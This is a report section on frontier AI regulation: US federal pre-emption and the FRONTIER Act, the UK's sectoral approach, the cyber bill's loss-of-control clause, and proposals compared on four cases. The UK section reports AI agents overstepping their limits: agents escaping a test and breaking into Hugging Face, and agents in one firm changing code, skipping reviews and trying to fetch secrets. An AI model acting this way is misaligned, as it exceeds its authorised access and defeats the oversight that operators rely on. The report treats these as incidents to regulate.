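The federal government required little of developers and tried to stop states from requiring more. Pre-emption, by which federal law displaces state law, normally requires a statute. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill (Broadband Breakfast, *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook*, 2026). President Trump's Executive Order 14365 of 11 December 2025 then created a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court and withheld some broadband funds from states with "onerous" AI laws. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission proposed a policy statement under which federal regulation would override a law like Colorado's where the two conflict. EPIC replied that the commission has no power to pre-empt state law.

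Political pressure has worked against one state bill, though the legal theory is untested. Utah's HB 286 would have covered developers above 10^26 operations, with the heaviest duties for those earning at least $500 million. In February 2026 the White House told the state senate's Republican leader that the bill was "unfixable", according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). The bill had passed a House committee without dissent, but it died in the Senate.

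In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft bill that would have barred states for three years from "specifically regulating the development" of AI models, as quoted in eWeek's *AI Regulation Preemption Bill Could Reshape Enterprise Compliance*. On 23 July they introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act. The *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* (2026), from Trahan's office, names SB 53, RAISE and SB 315 as the laws the act is meant to displace.

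The bill keeps the threshold of 10^26 operations, including later modification, but is stricter than the state laws in several ways:

- A loss of control would count as a critical safety incident even if nobody was hurt.
- Help with a cyber weapon would count toward catastrophic risk, so human direction would no longer exclude it.
- Releasing a model's parameters, or letting customers fine-tune it, could count as a substantial modification and require a new transparency report.
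- The Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model's development, release or internal use for a limited time if it posed an imminent catastrophic risk.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would place heavier duties on large developers, defined as those with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years. This would cover many well-funded laboratories that California's revenue test leaves out, but not those without revenue. The responsible official could raise the compute threshold but not lower it, even to account for better algorithms.

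The technology industry argues for one national standard. At a conference on 1 December, Matt Schruers, the head of a technology trade association, warned that differing state rules burden smaller businesses most, as Keith (2026) reports in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*. That concern is fair for laws like Colorado's, which affect ordinary employers and lenders, but it applies less to the three frontier laws, which are nearly uniform and do not cover small companies.

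The July bill would preserve state rules for deployers and users, so rules like the FDA's and Colorado's would survive. But section 9(b) could keep the regulatory gap open, because it would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations on artificial intelligence developers" in risk transparency, audits and incident reporting. If courts interpreted that to include developers below the 10^26 threshold, California could not extend incident reporting to them or to companies that modify models, and the federal act would not cover them either.

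Trahan proposed a remedy on 19 November, after Democrats had won both houses of Congress. Under her revised outline, the federal act would override only state laws that protect people less than it does. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Congress had passed no comprehensive AI law by the start of December, and the FRONTIER Act will lapse in January 2027 unless the new Congress takes it up again.

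## The United Kingdom's sector regulators and the proposed frontier law, 2025 to 2026

The United Kingdom has no compute threshold in law and no general AI act, so the duties attached to an AI system depend almost entirely on who uses it and for what. A 2023 white paper left AI to existing regulators, and in 2024 the government said the most capable general-purpose models would eventually need binding rules. Labour took office that July and, in its first King's Speech, which sets out a government's legislative plans, promised requirements for the developers of the most powerful models. By early December 2026 it had not introduced a bill to impose them.

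### The testing bill that lapsed

Labour first planned a short bill requiring those developers to submit their models to the government's AI Security Institute (AISI) for testing. AISI already tested leading models, but only when the companies agreed. The Guardian reported in June 2025 that ministers had put the short bill aside in favour of a wider one on safety and copyright, planned for the next session of Parliament. That session opened in May 2026 with a King's Speech that contained no AI bill, and the plan for compulsory testing lapsed.

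The short bill would have closed only part of the gap. Labour's manifesto had promised rules for the "handful of companies" with the most powerful models. Under such rules, neither the developer of the 70-billion-parameter model in the earlier examples nor anyone who modified it would have had any duties. The bill would have mattered most for the leading closed models, because their developers could no longer have refused a test or delivered a model too late for the results to affect its release.

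Ministers meanwhile talked mostly about growth. In a December 2025 debate on AI safety, recorded in Parallel Parliament's *AI Safety* (2025), the minister who replied to MPs described science, technology and AI as the source of future prosperity and listed new AI investment zones in Wales, Oxfordshire and the north-east. Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, later told a committee that the country would benefit from AI only if people trusted it enough to adopt it. In the same evidence, published by UK Parliament, he objected to treating innovation and safety as a trade-off.

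Andy Burnham became prime minister in July 2026, and AI at first seemed "largely peripheral" to him, according to a Financial Times comment quoted in The Week's *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?* The government abolished its science and technology department, which had proposed the main cyber security bill before Parliament, and transferred the bill to the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport. By October ministers sounded more willing to regulate. "We will legislate wherever necessary," Narayan said in the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026). He told AI companies not to release systems whose risks they could not adequately control, though no British law gave him the power to stop a release.

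### Where the sector regulators can act

Existing regulators can handle some of the earlier examples reasonably well. British law, like American law, treats software intended for diagnosis as a medical device, so the medicines and devices regulator oversees the medical-software company's diagnostic version, but normally not its letter-drafting version.

The employer that ranks 400 job applicants with a general assistant must comply with the Equality Act, which prohibits discrimination. UK data-protection law gives applicants less protection than EU law does. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 relaxed the restriction on fully automated decisions, which now applies mainly to decisions that rely on sensitive data such as health or ethnicity. The employer can now often lawfully reject the 360 lowest-ranked applicants without opening their applications, but it must tell them about the automated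 decision, let them contest it and provide human review if they ask.

In both examples, the regulator can find a company with a known purpose and hold it responsible. Chatbots and personal AI agents are harder to regulate, because one product may have many purposes, and the company that knows most about the model may not be the one the regulator supervises.

### Chatbots and the Online Safety Act

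The Online Safety Act of 2023 mainly covers search services and services where users encounter content from other users. Ofcom, the communications regulator, can fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide revenue for breaking the Act. Parliament drafted most of the Act before chatbots became popular, and Ofcom explained in November 2024 how the Act applied to them.

Suppose three companies build chatbots on the same model:

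- The first lets users create characters and share them with each other. It is a user-to-user service, so the Act applies.
- The second searches many websites to answer questions, which makes it a search service, and the Act applies again.
- The third offers a companion that talks to one person at a time and neither searches the web nor shares anything. Unless it produces pornography, for which the Act requires age checks, it is outside the Act.

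The third chatbot could give a teenager the same dangerous advice as the other two, but the Act did not cover it because a private conversation with a machine fit none of its categories. Those categories are based on how content reaches people, although rules on use are supposed to be based on harm.

The problem became public in January 2026, when people used Grok, xAI's chatbot, to make sexualised images of real women and of children. Ofcom opened an investigation into the social network X, where many of the images appeared. Ofcom said it could not use the Act against the making of illegal images in the separate Grok app because of how the Act treats chatbots. In February the government promised to bring all chatbot providers under the Act's duties on illegal content. The House of Lords held votes on chatbots in March, during the passage of the Crime and Policing Bill.

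That bill became law in the spring. Mondaq's *UK Government Commits To Introducing Social Media Restrictions For Children* reports that the law makes it a crime to make, adapt, supply or offer to supply "nudification" tools, which turn ordinary photographs into fake nude images. It also gives online platforms 48 hours to take down intimate images shared without consent.

Because the offence includes the word "adapt", somebody who fine-tunes an open-weight image model to undress people in photographs could commit it with a few dollars of compute, a job too small to meet the European Commission's one-third criterion. The offence is easier to apply to a tool made for the purpose than to a general image generator that produces such pictures when a user words the request cleverly. It does not cover a companion chatbot that gives bad advice in text. Parliament has criminalised one harmful use of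 general-purpose models, and it would have to identify each further use separately.

### Banks and customers' AI agents

An AI agent is a system that carries out a multi-step task with little supervision, such as comparing hotels, choosing one and paying for it. Some banks have blocked agents from acting on customers' accounts because it is unclear who is responsible when an agent makes a mistake.

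British payment law turns on whether the customer consented to a payment. If the customer did not, the bank must normally refund the money, unless the customer acted fraudulently or was grossly negligent with passwords and other security details. Suppose a customer tells an agent to book a hotel for up to £200, and the agent pays £900 to a fake booking site. There are at least three plausible answers:

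- The customer chose the agent and let it pay, so the payment was authorised and the customer bears the loss.
- The customer consented only to £200, so the payment was unauthorised and the bank must refund it.
- The customer gave the agent the account's login details, which was grossly negligent, so the bank owes nothing.

A separate rule makes banks reimburse people whom fraudsters trick into sending bank transfers, up to £85,000. The sending and receiving banks split the cost. In the hotel example, the fraudster deceived the agent, and the customer may never have seen the fake site. A court could treat the agent as the customer's tool and apply the rule, but a bank cannot be sure that it would.

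None of these answers makes the agent's developer pay. The bank or the customer might sue the developer, but they would first have to show that the model was at fault, and they have no right to see its training records or safety tests. Blocking agents is therefore a sensible precaution for the bank, but it disadvantages customers, including disabled people who could benefit from an agent that handles payments.

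The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates financial firms, responded on 24 November 2026 with guidance on existing duties. Infosecurity Magazine's *Address AI Agent Risks or Face Action, FCA Warns Financial Firms* reports that firms should consider what they might owe if they accept an agent's instructions, and whether they should accept payments from agents at all. Senior managers remain responsible even if another company supplies the agent, and they must understand how autonomous their systems are and be able to control the risks in real time. The FCA can fine firms, ban individuals from regulated work and prosecute.

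The guidance makes clear whom the FCA will blame, but it does not resolve the hotel example. It also tells firms to consider refusing agents' payments, which may encourage them to block more. The guidance cannot give a bank's managers the information they need, because the FCA can make them responsible for understanding a model without requiring its developer to explain it. Under a 2023 law, the Treasury can designate critical suppliers to the financial sector, which puts them directly under the financial regulators. That could cover a large AI developer on which many banks depend, though probably not the maker of an agent that customers choose for themselves.

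A personal agent that reads email, shops and pays can concern several regulators at once. On 16 November the heads of the FCA, Ofcom, the competition authority and the data-protection regulator wrote to ministers about agents due to launch in the UK. KBY Technologies' *UK Regulators' Letter on Personal AI Agents*, a software vendor's news item, reports that the regulators think existing law applies and want firms to approach them before launching. The sector-led framework is working as intended here, with regulators cooperating on a product that none of them covers alone. But each would examine the agent's effects in its own field, and none is responsible for testing the model for dangerous behaviour in general.

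In November the financial regulators also proposed joint guidance on cyber attacks, partly because AI agents now carry out some attacks faster than firms can respond. A&O Shearman's *Proposed Financial Services Cyber And AI Guidance* (2026), a law-firm note, explains that this guidance too would clarify existing requirements without adding new rules. The guidance would not cover the British branches of overseas firms.

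### The cyber bill and its AI-agent clause

The closest thing to new British legislation on advanced AI is one clause in a bill about something else. The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, introduced in November 2025, updates rules from 2018 on the security of essential services such as health care, energy, water and transport. Twelve regulators enforce those rules, each in its own field. Mondaq's *Data And Cyber School* lists who would come under the bill in addition to the operators of essential services and the online marketplaces, search engines and cloud companies already covered:

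- medium-sized and large companies that manage other organisations' IT;
- data centres with a capacity of at least 1 megawatt, or 10 megawatts if a company runs one only for itself;
- companies that remotely control large amounts of electricity demand in consumer appliances;
- suppliers that a regulator designates as critical, because a disruption to them could significantly affect the economy or daily life.

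The regime already covers some accidents involving AI. The government's *Summary of the Bill* includes disruption from equipment failure and human error as well as hacking, so a software breakdown at a hospital may count as an incident even if nobody attacked it. The rules said little about why an AI system had failed. In February 2026 the opposition Conservative MP Ben Spencer proposed that incident reports should indicate whether a new kind of failure by a machine-learning system was involved, even if somebody prevented the damage (TheyWorkForYou, *Clause 15*, 2026).

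A more ambitious proposal in the UK Parliament, *Amendment NC12 to Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill*, would have allowed ministers to obtain "last-resort" powers for AI emergencies, including those caused by systems that escape human oversight.

After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, the government tabled its own amendment on 19 October, and the House of Lords added the clause to the bill a week later. The clause would let ministers make regulations giving authorities powers to gather information about incidents caused by a "loss of oversight or control" of an AI agent. According to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*, the aim is to understand how these incidents occur and prevent more of them, and the government will consult industry on the regulations. The clause leaves important definitions to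 ministers, so it doesn't settle exactly which systems or failures it covers.

The government chose a trigger that depends on what an agent did, so it needs no estimate of training compute and covers a fine-tuned model as easily as the original. A company that fine-tunes an agent for 30 dollars and lets it run a water company's pumps could fall within the clause when the agent goes wrong. But the clause applies only after something has happened, so it doesn't require anyone to test an agent beforehand.

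In the comment article *Cyber security*, Miller, whose company monitors its own AI agents, points out another weakness, which is that a business cannot lose oversight of agents it never watched. His company found its agents changing colleagues' code, skipping compulsory reviews and, in one case, trying to fetch secrets from live systems, often 50 to 100 steps into a task. Ministers could answer the objection by defining loss of control to include cases where an operator never had the control it should have had. Otherwise, a company that doesn't monitor its agents might have less to explain than one that does.

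Miller also reports that near misses would be disclosed voluntarily, if at all. His defences stopped the agent that tried to get the secrets, so there was no incident to trigger the clause. In October the Cabinet Office said it would examine how to identify and report near misses, which suggests that ministers see the problem. Compulsory reporting could send a regulator thousands of trivial reports, because an agent may try a forbidden command and be refused many times a day.

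### Whether the clause covers model developers

The clause applies only to operators regulated under the cyber regime, and training a model does not make a company one of them. A developer is covered only for another reason, such as selling cloud computing, running a large data centre in the United Kingdom or being designated a critical supplier. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, therefore goes too far in claiming that the clause would let the government regulate AI companies anywhere in the world, with wide discretion to inspect them and test their products.

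Smith is right that being based abroad does not fully protect a company. The 2018 rules already cover overseas cloud companies and search engines that serve British customers, and require them to appoint a representative in the country. An American company that develops models and also sells cloud computing may therefore have duties as a cloud provider. It was unclear whether selling access to a model is itself a digital service under the bill, so Baroness Kidron and Lord Clement-Jones proposed adding "an AI product or service" to the definition. According to the explanatory statement published by UK Parliament, the amendment was a way to find out whether the existing words include generative models and agents.

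The most promising way to cover a developer under the bill is to designate it as a critical supplier. If many hospitals relied on one company's model and its failure would disrupt care across the country, a regulator could argue that the company met the test. But the test concerns dependence on the supplier, not the danger of its model, so a company with a dangerous model that no essential service uses would not qualify.

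The data-centre rule would cover UK sites large enough to train a model up to the EU's compute threshold, but only for their security and continuity. If each AI chip draws about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling, a 10-megawatt site can run about 7,000 chips. At the chip speed used earlier for the 70-billion-parameter model, they could perform 10^25 operations, the EU's threshold, in about 33 days. The regulator would have no reason under these rules to ask what a developer was training there. Many of the leading models are trained abroad anyway.

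The table applies the narrower reading of the clause to five events.

| Event | Loss of control of an agent? | Who would have to answer under the cyber regime |
|---|---|---|
| A hospital's scheduling agent ignores its instructions and cancels appointments | Yes | The hospital |
| A developer's agents escape from a test and break into a water company | Yes, but the developer lost control | The water company, and the developer only if the regime covers it for another reason |
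| Criminals use an agent to attack an electricity network | Probably not, because the criminals are in control | The network operator, under the ordinary reporting rules |
| A shop's agent publishes its customers' addresses | Yes | Nobody, though data-protection law applies to the shop |
| Criminals use AI tools to attack a government department | Probably not | Nobody, unless ministers extend the regime to departments |

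The second event resembles the break-in at Hugging Face. The water company could hand over records of what the agents did on its computers, but the explanation of why they escaped would be in the developer's records. The clause would help most when the organisation that suffers an incident also runs the agent, and least in incidents like the one that prompted it.

When MPs debated the bill in late November, Dame Chi Onwurah asked what kind of case the clause would cover. According to Miller, the minister had no example ready and thought he might need to reply by letter. The minister may only have been badly briefed, but the lack of an example is consistent with the clause's main terms not yet being defined.

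The bill had not received Royal Assent, the final step before it becomes law, by the start of December. On 30 November Burnham told the Liaison Committee, a group of senior MPs who question the prime minister, that the government would pass it. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* says ministers still planned a further amendment, and ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns* still called the bill "upcoming" on 1 December. Even after Royal Assent, the clause will create no new duties until ministers consult and make regulations, so it is unlikely to bind anyone before 2027.

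The extra amendment followed a cyber attack on the Department for Work and Pensions, which pays benefits and pensions. The department announced disruption to some online services on 27 November, and Burnham said the speed and nature of the attack suggested that AI tools had enabled it. According to IBTimes UK's *DWP Cyber Attack Raises AI Threat Fears* (2026), investigators had not finished their work, and the government had not identified the tools. The amendment would commit the government only to reviewing whether the bill should cover its own services.

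Even a wider bill might not treat such an attack as an AI incident. The National Cyber Security Centre, the government's cyber defence agency, told organisations in November that AI-assisted attacks had risen markedly since September. Attackers were exploiting known weaknesses, but faster, more persistently and more cheaply than before. Criminal law covers the attackers, if the police can find them, and the bill covers the defences of the organisations they attack. Neither covers the developer of the model the attackers used, which could well be an open-weight model.

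### Parliament's calls for an AI regulator

Several groups in Parliament want to go further. In September 2026 the Joint Committee on Human Rights called for a comprehensive AI bill and a single regulator. On 18 November the Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee published *Guardrails for growth: AI safety and security*, which identifies ten gaps in the UK's arrangements. The committee proposes a separate regulator and wants AI to be reassessed after material changes.

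Reassessment after material changes is directly relevant to fine-tuning, because a model that passed its tests may behave differently after further training. If "material" referred to the amount of training, the rule would miss the small fine-tuning jobs that remove a model's safeguards, as the EU's rule does. If it referred to a change in behaviour, the rule would cover those jobs, but somebody would have to test the model to find out that it had changed.

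The duty is also easier to place on a developer that updates its own closed model, because the developer knows about every change and can test each version. Someone who makes a material change to an open-weight model may not intend to tell a regulator. A regulator could still bar hospitals and banks from using modified models that nobody had reassessed, which would protect the people they serve. This would not affect modified models that circulate outside regulated services.

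One practical reason to keep a regulator separate from AISI is that companies show the institute unreleased models voluntarily, and they might show less to a body that could fine them for what it found. But a new regulator would need the institute's expertise, and would have to recruit from the same small group of specialists or depend on AISI's results. Mondaq's *Digital Explainer* describes three amendments to the cyber bill from Lord Tarassenko in the Lords, which instead concern statutory powers for AISI itself. With such powers, the institute could insist on a test that a company refused.

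Lord Birt objected that the bill covers only 12 infrastructure sectors and leaves out too much of the economy. He proposed a single Office for Cyber Resilience, which could recommend adding sectors to the rules as threats appeared. If the same model caused an agent to fail at a hospital in March and at a water company in April, a central body would see both incidents, whereas two regulators would each see one and might not suspect the model. Lord Holmes supported Lord Birt's plan and had earlier proposed a single AI regulator in a bill of his own.

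The government resisted a single cyber regulator during the Lords debates, and it has kept to sectoral regulation of AI. Its reasoning is partly sound, because a medical regulator understands diagnosis and a financial regulator understands lending, while a general AI regulator would have to acquire that knowledge or defer to those who have it. This supports leaving hospitals and banks with their present regulators, but it doesn't settle who should deal with a general-purpose model before any hospital or bank has bought it.

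The argument that regulation would harm growth is weaker against a law for frontier developers than against a law like the EU's AI Act. A testing requirement for a handful of very large companies, most of them American, would directly cost British start-ups and ordinary businesses almost nothing. Ministers have more reason to worry that those companies might delay their models in the United Kingdom, which is a small part of their market, or stop cooperating with AISI beyond what the law demanded.

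Burnham has put more weight on international agreement. He wants governments to adopt four "guardrails": humans should be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in, developers should disclose risks and report incidents quickly, independent experts should check how developers manage the risks, and the public should be confident that AI is a force for good. The United Kingdom takes on the G20 presidency in 2027 and hopes the group will agree a "Manchester Compact". AISI is due to publish details of new standards for discussion before the G20 meeting in Miami. Burnham has also created a Cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair. The Budget added £500 million for testing frontier models, AI-powered cyber defences and the protection of schools, hospitals and councils.

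International standards would suit a country with few frontier developers, because they could affect training abroad. But they are slow, and a summit agreement does not by itself bind any company. Based on AISI's figures, time appears to be short. AISI had found that the length of cyber tasks AI could complete alone was doubling every eight months. In February 2026 it revised the doubling time to under five months, and newer models have since improved faster still, according to ITPro.

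For now the government is asking companies to be transparent and offering to evaluate their models. Stuart Harvey, who runs the data company Datactics, told ITPro that the country should consider making transparency a condition of operating there. Parliament could do that without waiting for the G20, and it would give AISI a right to information that it now has to request. The government could enforce the condition against a company that sells a closed model to British customers, but enforcement would be much harder against a foreign developer that publishes an open-weight model and has no paying customers or office in Britain.

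## Proposals for closing the gap, compared on the same cases

Researchers and legislators have proposed several ways to cover the models and companies that compute thresholds and application-level rules miss. The proposals would put duties on different people, so the comparison tries each of them on the same four cases:

- Triage model: a supplier fine-tunes an open-weight model with 4 × 10^19 FLOP, about 30 dollars' worth of compute, and sells it to hospitals to help decide which patients a doctor sees first.
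- Stripped model: somebody fine-tunes an open-weight model until it stops refusing harmful requests, then publishes the result.
- Efficient model: a laboratory trains a model with 5 × 10^24 FLOP, below the EU and American thresholds, and it performs like models above them.
- Internal model: a large company trains its strongest model with 2 × 10^26 FLOP and uses it only for its own research and programming.

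Current law handles the triage model fairly well, because medical-device rules normally apply to software sold for that purpose. California's SB 53 covers the internal model, but lawyers dispute whether the EU's AI Act does. The stripped and efficient models largely fall outside current law.

### Regulating companies by what they spend

*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, 2025) proposes imposing duties on companies that spend a large amount on AI, because a company's spending is easier to establish than the danger of any one of its models. Its sample wording covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on developing broadly capable AI in the previous calendar year, or plans to do so in the current one. The paper leaves the duties open. They could range from regular disclosures to constant inspection like that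 of nuclear power plants.

The duties would apply to everything the company does at the frontier. Some dangers have little to do with any particular model, such as the theft of a secret training method or sabotage by a poorly vetted employee. Others come from combining models. In one of Ball and Ramakrishnan's examples, a developer has a highly autonomous model that lacks dangerous biological knowledge and a much weaker model that has it. A rule that examined each model separately could miss the risk of the two working together.

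With a spending trigger, regulators also don't need to decide what counts as a new model, which is difficult when developers keep fine-tuning and combining old ones. Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest that developers could disclose major new capabilities at regular intervals and report any decision likely to add substantial capability or risk, whatever they call it. Regulators would not have to decide whether a failed training run counts toward a compute total, or whether a small model should be covered because a larger covered model designed it.

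A company could try to evade the trigger by dividing its spending among subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that American corporate, labour and banking law already has ways to treat a company and its subsidiaries as one, and that so few firms work at the frontier that an attempt would be easy to notice.

The more serious objection is that the trigger leaves out developers that spend less than $1 billion a year. At Heim and Koessler's prices, $1 billion would pay for about 250 training runs of the size Epoch AI estimates for Kimi K2.5. Staff and experiments add a great deal to the cost of training, but a laboratory could still produce a strong open-weight model for well under $1 billion a year. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that dangerous capabilities may spread to models far behind the frontier, and say they "do not have any very good answer" to how the law should deal with them. They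 recommend heavy investment in protecting critical infrastructure, partly by using frontier models for defence.

American lawmakers have already moved partway in this direction. Ball and Ramakrishnan describe a possible intermediate step in which a model trained with more than 10^26 operations triggers the law, but the duties cover the developer's wider conduct. SB 53 works roughly like this. The proposed FRONTIER Act is closer to a spending trigger because its heavier duties depend partly on the developer spending $1 billion over three years, which averages a third of Ball and Ramakrishnan's annual figure.

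### Duties for modifiers, or for the developers they rely on

A rule triggered by spending does not cover someone who modifies a model for a few dollars. Williams and colleagues, writing about the EU and the United Kingdom, compare three ways to deal with people who modify models. Governments could regulate them directly, require upstream developers to reduce the risks of modification, or rely only on voluntary guidance and injured people's ordinary right to sue.

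Williams and colleagues would begin with guidance. Modifiers would, for example, update the original documentation to reflect their changes and assess any change they suspected of adding risk. Any law on upstream developers should then require them to identify which modifications could make their models unacceptably dangerous, and to install safeguards where feasible. A company that sells fine-tuning as a service could check who its customers are or forbid certain modifications. Williams and colleagues would regulate modifiers directly only if harm continued despite these measures.

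For that last step they sketch a test with three questions:

1. Do the rules already cover the original model? If not, the modifier has no duties.
2. Did the modifier significantly alter the safeguards, intentionally or knowingly? If so, it has duties.
3. If not, does it have some other reason to believe that the change could have created an unacceptable risk? Warning signs include advice from the upstream developer, a large gain in ability in a high-risk field and heavy use of compute.

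A modifier that met the test would have to register with an authority, describe the modification and its plans for the model, and show that the risk remained acceptable or that other measures contained it. The test improves considerably on the Commission's one-third criterion because it would cover the deliberate removal of safeguards, however little compute that took.

Upstream duties work best for closed models, because the developer of an open-weight model cannot control copies. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) reports that the EU's code of practice addresses this by encouraging safeguards before release, clear documentation and warnings to downstream users. Developers of closed models, however, might forbid all modification to protect themselves, which would strengthen the largest companies at the expense of those that build on their work.

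The main difficulty with regulating modifiers directly is enforcement, since there are thousands of them and those who strip safeguards to cause harm are the least likely to register. Start-ups would also find registration and testing harder to afford than large companies would.

### Triggers based on tested capability

Rules could apply to any model that performs well enough on tests of dangerous abilities, regardless of its training compute or developer. The American order of June 2026 already uses classified cyber tests to select models, but only from developers that volunteer. Ansari describes a broader proposal by a researcher named Watson to replace compute-centred rules with a weighted framework covering several sources of capability. Ball and Ramakrishnan would cautiously consider a rule for any developer whose model clearly shows highly dangerous abilities or tendencies.

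They are cautious because researchers still disagree about which abilities and tendencies are dangerous, and about what evidence would show that a model has them. They also warn that such a rule would give developers a reason not to look for dangerous abilities, since finding one would bring legal duties. Governments and the public currently depend on developers for much of what they know about these abilities, so discouraging testing could leave them knowing less. Dangerous abilities may also appear during training, when they are hardest to measure.

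Wang and colleagues doubt the tests used on general-purpose models. An evaluator can compare a loan-default model's predictions with what borrowers did. That test has an obvious target and a limited range of inputs, and another evaluator can reproduce the result. A general-purpose model has no single task to test, so evaluators use sets of questions that often have little in common with the work people give it.

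A regulator could reduce developers' incentive to avoid testing for capabilities by requiring tests from every developer in some class, or by running the tests itself. It would then need a simple way to choose the class, usually training compute. A capability trigger is therefore easier to use after a compute filter than in place of one. The filter would have to be low enough to include the efficient model, so many weaker models would be tested as well.

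### Regulating uses and keeping technical triggers rare

Wang and colleagues would regulate uses and keep technical triggers as a last resort. They warn that companies redesign their products to avoid technical definitions. When EU legislation singled out crops altered with recombinant DNA, seed producers turned to chemicals and radiation that cause random mutations. The resulting crops had commercially desirable traits but fell outside the definition, and they may be at least as risky as the regulated crops.

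For catastrophic misuse, Wang and colleagues would examine every step between a harmful intention and the harm. Making a biological weapon still takes materials and laboratory skill, so governments can screen orders for biological materials, license researchers and secure laboratories. They should also check whether AI is making any of these barriers easier to pass. This approach works well against the stripped model when the harm requires physical materials, but much less well against cyberattacks, where an attacker may need little more than the model and a computer.

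*Why Context, Not Compute, is the Key to AI Governance* (Frazier and Reddie, 2025) also favours regulating by use, but with close attention to training data. A model trained mostly on English medical literature from North American hospitals may be unreliable on records from rural African clinics, however much compute its training took. The paper proposes that developers disclose what their data covers, where it came from and how old it is. An industry board, like the one that rates video games by age, or the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation could then rate models for particular uses.

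Their proposal suits the triage model, because the supplier's choice of patient records probably matters more than the $30 of compute. But it would be voluntary, and developers may refuse to share details of their data. In criticising the AI Act, Frazier and Reddie also wrongly write that it designates general-purpose systems as high-risk on the basis of compute. The high-risk category depends on use.

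Ball and Ramakrishnan object that users can't do much about dangers that arise in training. A hospital cannot easily tell whether a model tends to deceive people, and if the model does, a rule for hospitals would not help. They also doubt that rules for uses are less burdensome than rules for models. Their example is HB 1709, a bill that Texas legislators seriously considered until March 2025. It would have required risk plans and impact assessments for AI that affects access to jobs, loans and other services. On their reading, a small business that advertised a job on social media might have needed both, because the platform's algorithm chooses who sees the advertisement. They accept that a court might have rejected such a broad reading, but the business could not have relied on that.

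### Duties while the model is running

Heavy reasoning can make a model far more capable without further training, so some duties could apply when someone runs it. Ansari's *Beyond Training* examines 20 mechanisms for monitoring, verifying and controlling inference. Most depend on companies that run models for others, including cloud providers and developers that sell access. They could check customers' identities, keep records and block certain uses, much as banks help prevent money laundering.

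Ansari finds that 15 of the 20 mechanisms use technology already in commercial service. This rating covers only whether the technology exists, and a regulator would also need to trust the results. None of the mechanisms was adequate against a state-level operator determined to cheat. A second rater checked seven of the ratings, agreed on five, and rated the other two one point more cautiously.

Providers can't monitor somebody who runs an open-weight model on their own computer. Fine-tuning can also remove the controls built into a model, although a platform's own controls may survive. Monitoring inference raises privacy problems because it can mean reading what people ask, whereas counting the chips in a training run reveals little about individuals. Identity checks would also be harder to do than for training, because training customers rent large numbers of chips for long periods, while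 requests to a running model are small, numerous and often sent by other software.

### A general duty to prevent harm

Legislators could make developers responsible for preventing harm and leave them to decide how. According to Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026), Senate negotiators were discussing such a "duty of care" in September. Under the proposal, the commerce secretary could demand evidence that a developer was taking reasonable steps, and send government auditors to test its products. The negotiators were also discussing a role for federal courts when the government wanted to block a release, and a ban on states enforcing their own laws about some of the same risks. President Trump suggested he would not sign new rules.

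Reuters could not establish what would count as "reasonable", and this uncertainty is the main weakness of a general duty. A court can judge how a company handled familiar dangers by what careful companies normally do, but there may be no normal practice for a new kind of attack by an AI agent, so a developer might not know whether it had complied until after the damage.

Strict liability avoids the question by making a company pay for harm however careful it was. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (2026), a model bill from a group that campaigns for tighter control of advanced AI, would apply it to frontier developers whose models cause catastrophic harm. In a separate model bill on product liability, the institute (2026) argues that developers routinely use contracts to shift liability to companies with little ability to test the model, which could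 include the triage supplier.

Other bills cover more people. Vermont Legislature's *H.792* (2026) places safety obligations on both developers and deployers, and Malaysia's government is drafting a duty for both that would vary with the system's risk, according to Malay Mail's *Deputy minister* (2026). New Jersey's A5607 would require anyone who creates, distributes or offers a chatbot to ensure that using it "does not cause injury to a user". Legal 500's *New Jersey Bill Would Treat AI Chatbots As Products* (2026) notes that this could apply to a business with a customer-service chatbot on its website. A5607 was still in committee in November.

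OpenAI has backed Illinois' SB 3444, which would instead limit developers' liability for large-scale harm if they had not acted intentionally or recklessly and had published safety reports, according to Tech Newsday's *OpenAI supports state bill limiting liability for catastrophic AI harm* (2026).

Some liability exists without new legislation. A taskforce backed by the UK Ministry of Justice concluded that English negligence law can adapt to AI, and that developers might be liable if they created a "source of danger". But Mondaq's *AI Liability* notes that the taskforce expects contracts to settle most disputes within the supply chain. Williams and colleagues say that victims often cannot obtain the information they need to prove that a developer was careless, and that courts develop the law slowly. For a similar reason, Nonnecke (2026), in *Why Congress Must Codify a Chatbot Duty of Care*,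 wants a statutory duty to protect children, so that developers have to act before a child is hurt.

### Results on the four cases

The table shows what each proposal would do by itself. "Covered" means that somebody would have a relevant duty before any harm occurred.

| Proposal | Triage model | Stripped model | Efficient model | Internal model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present law | Covered by medical-device rules | Mostly not covered | Light duties in the EU, none under American state laws | Covered in California, disputed in the EU |
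| Company spending above $1 billion | Not covered | Modifier not covered | Covered only if the developer spends enough | Covered |
| Duties on modifiers | Probably not covered | Covered if rules apply to the original model | Not covered | Not covered |
| Duties on upstream developers | Original developer might have to give warnings | Original developer might have to test for it | Not covered | Not covered |
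| Tested capability | Probably not covered | Covered if somebody tests it | Covered if somebody tests it | Covered if somebody tests it |
| Rules for uses only | Covered | Covered only in a regulated use | Covered only in a regulated use | Rarely covered |
| Duties at inference | Covered on a hosted service | Covered on a hosted service | Covered on a hosted service | Covered, if at all, on a rented cloud |
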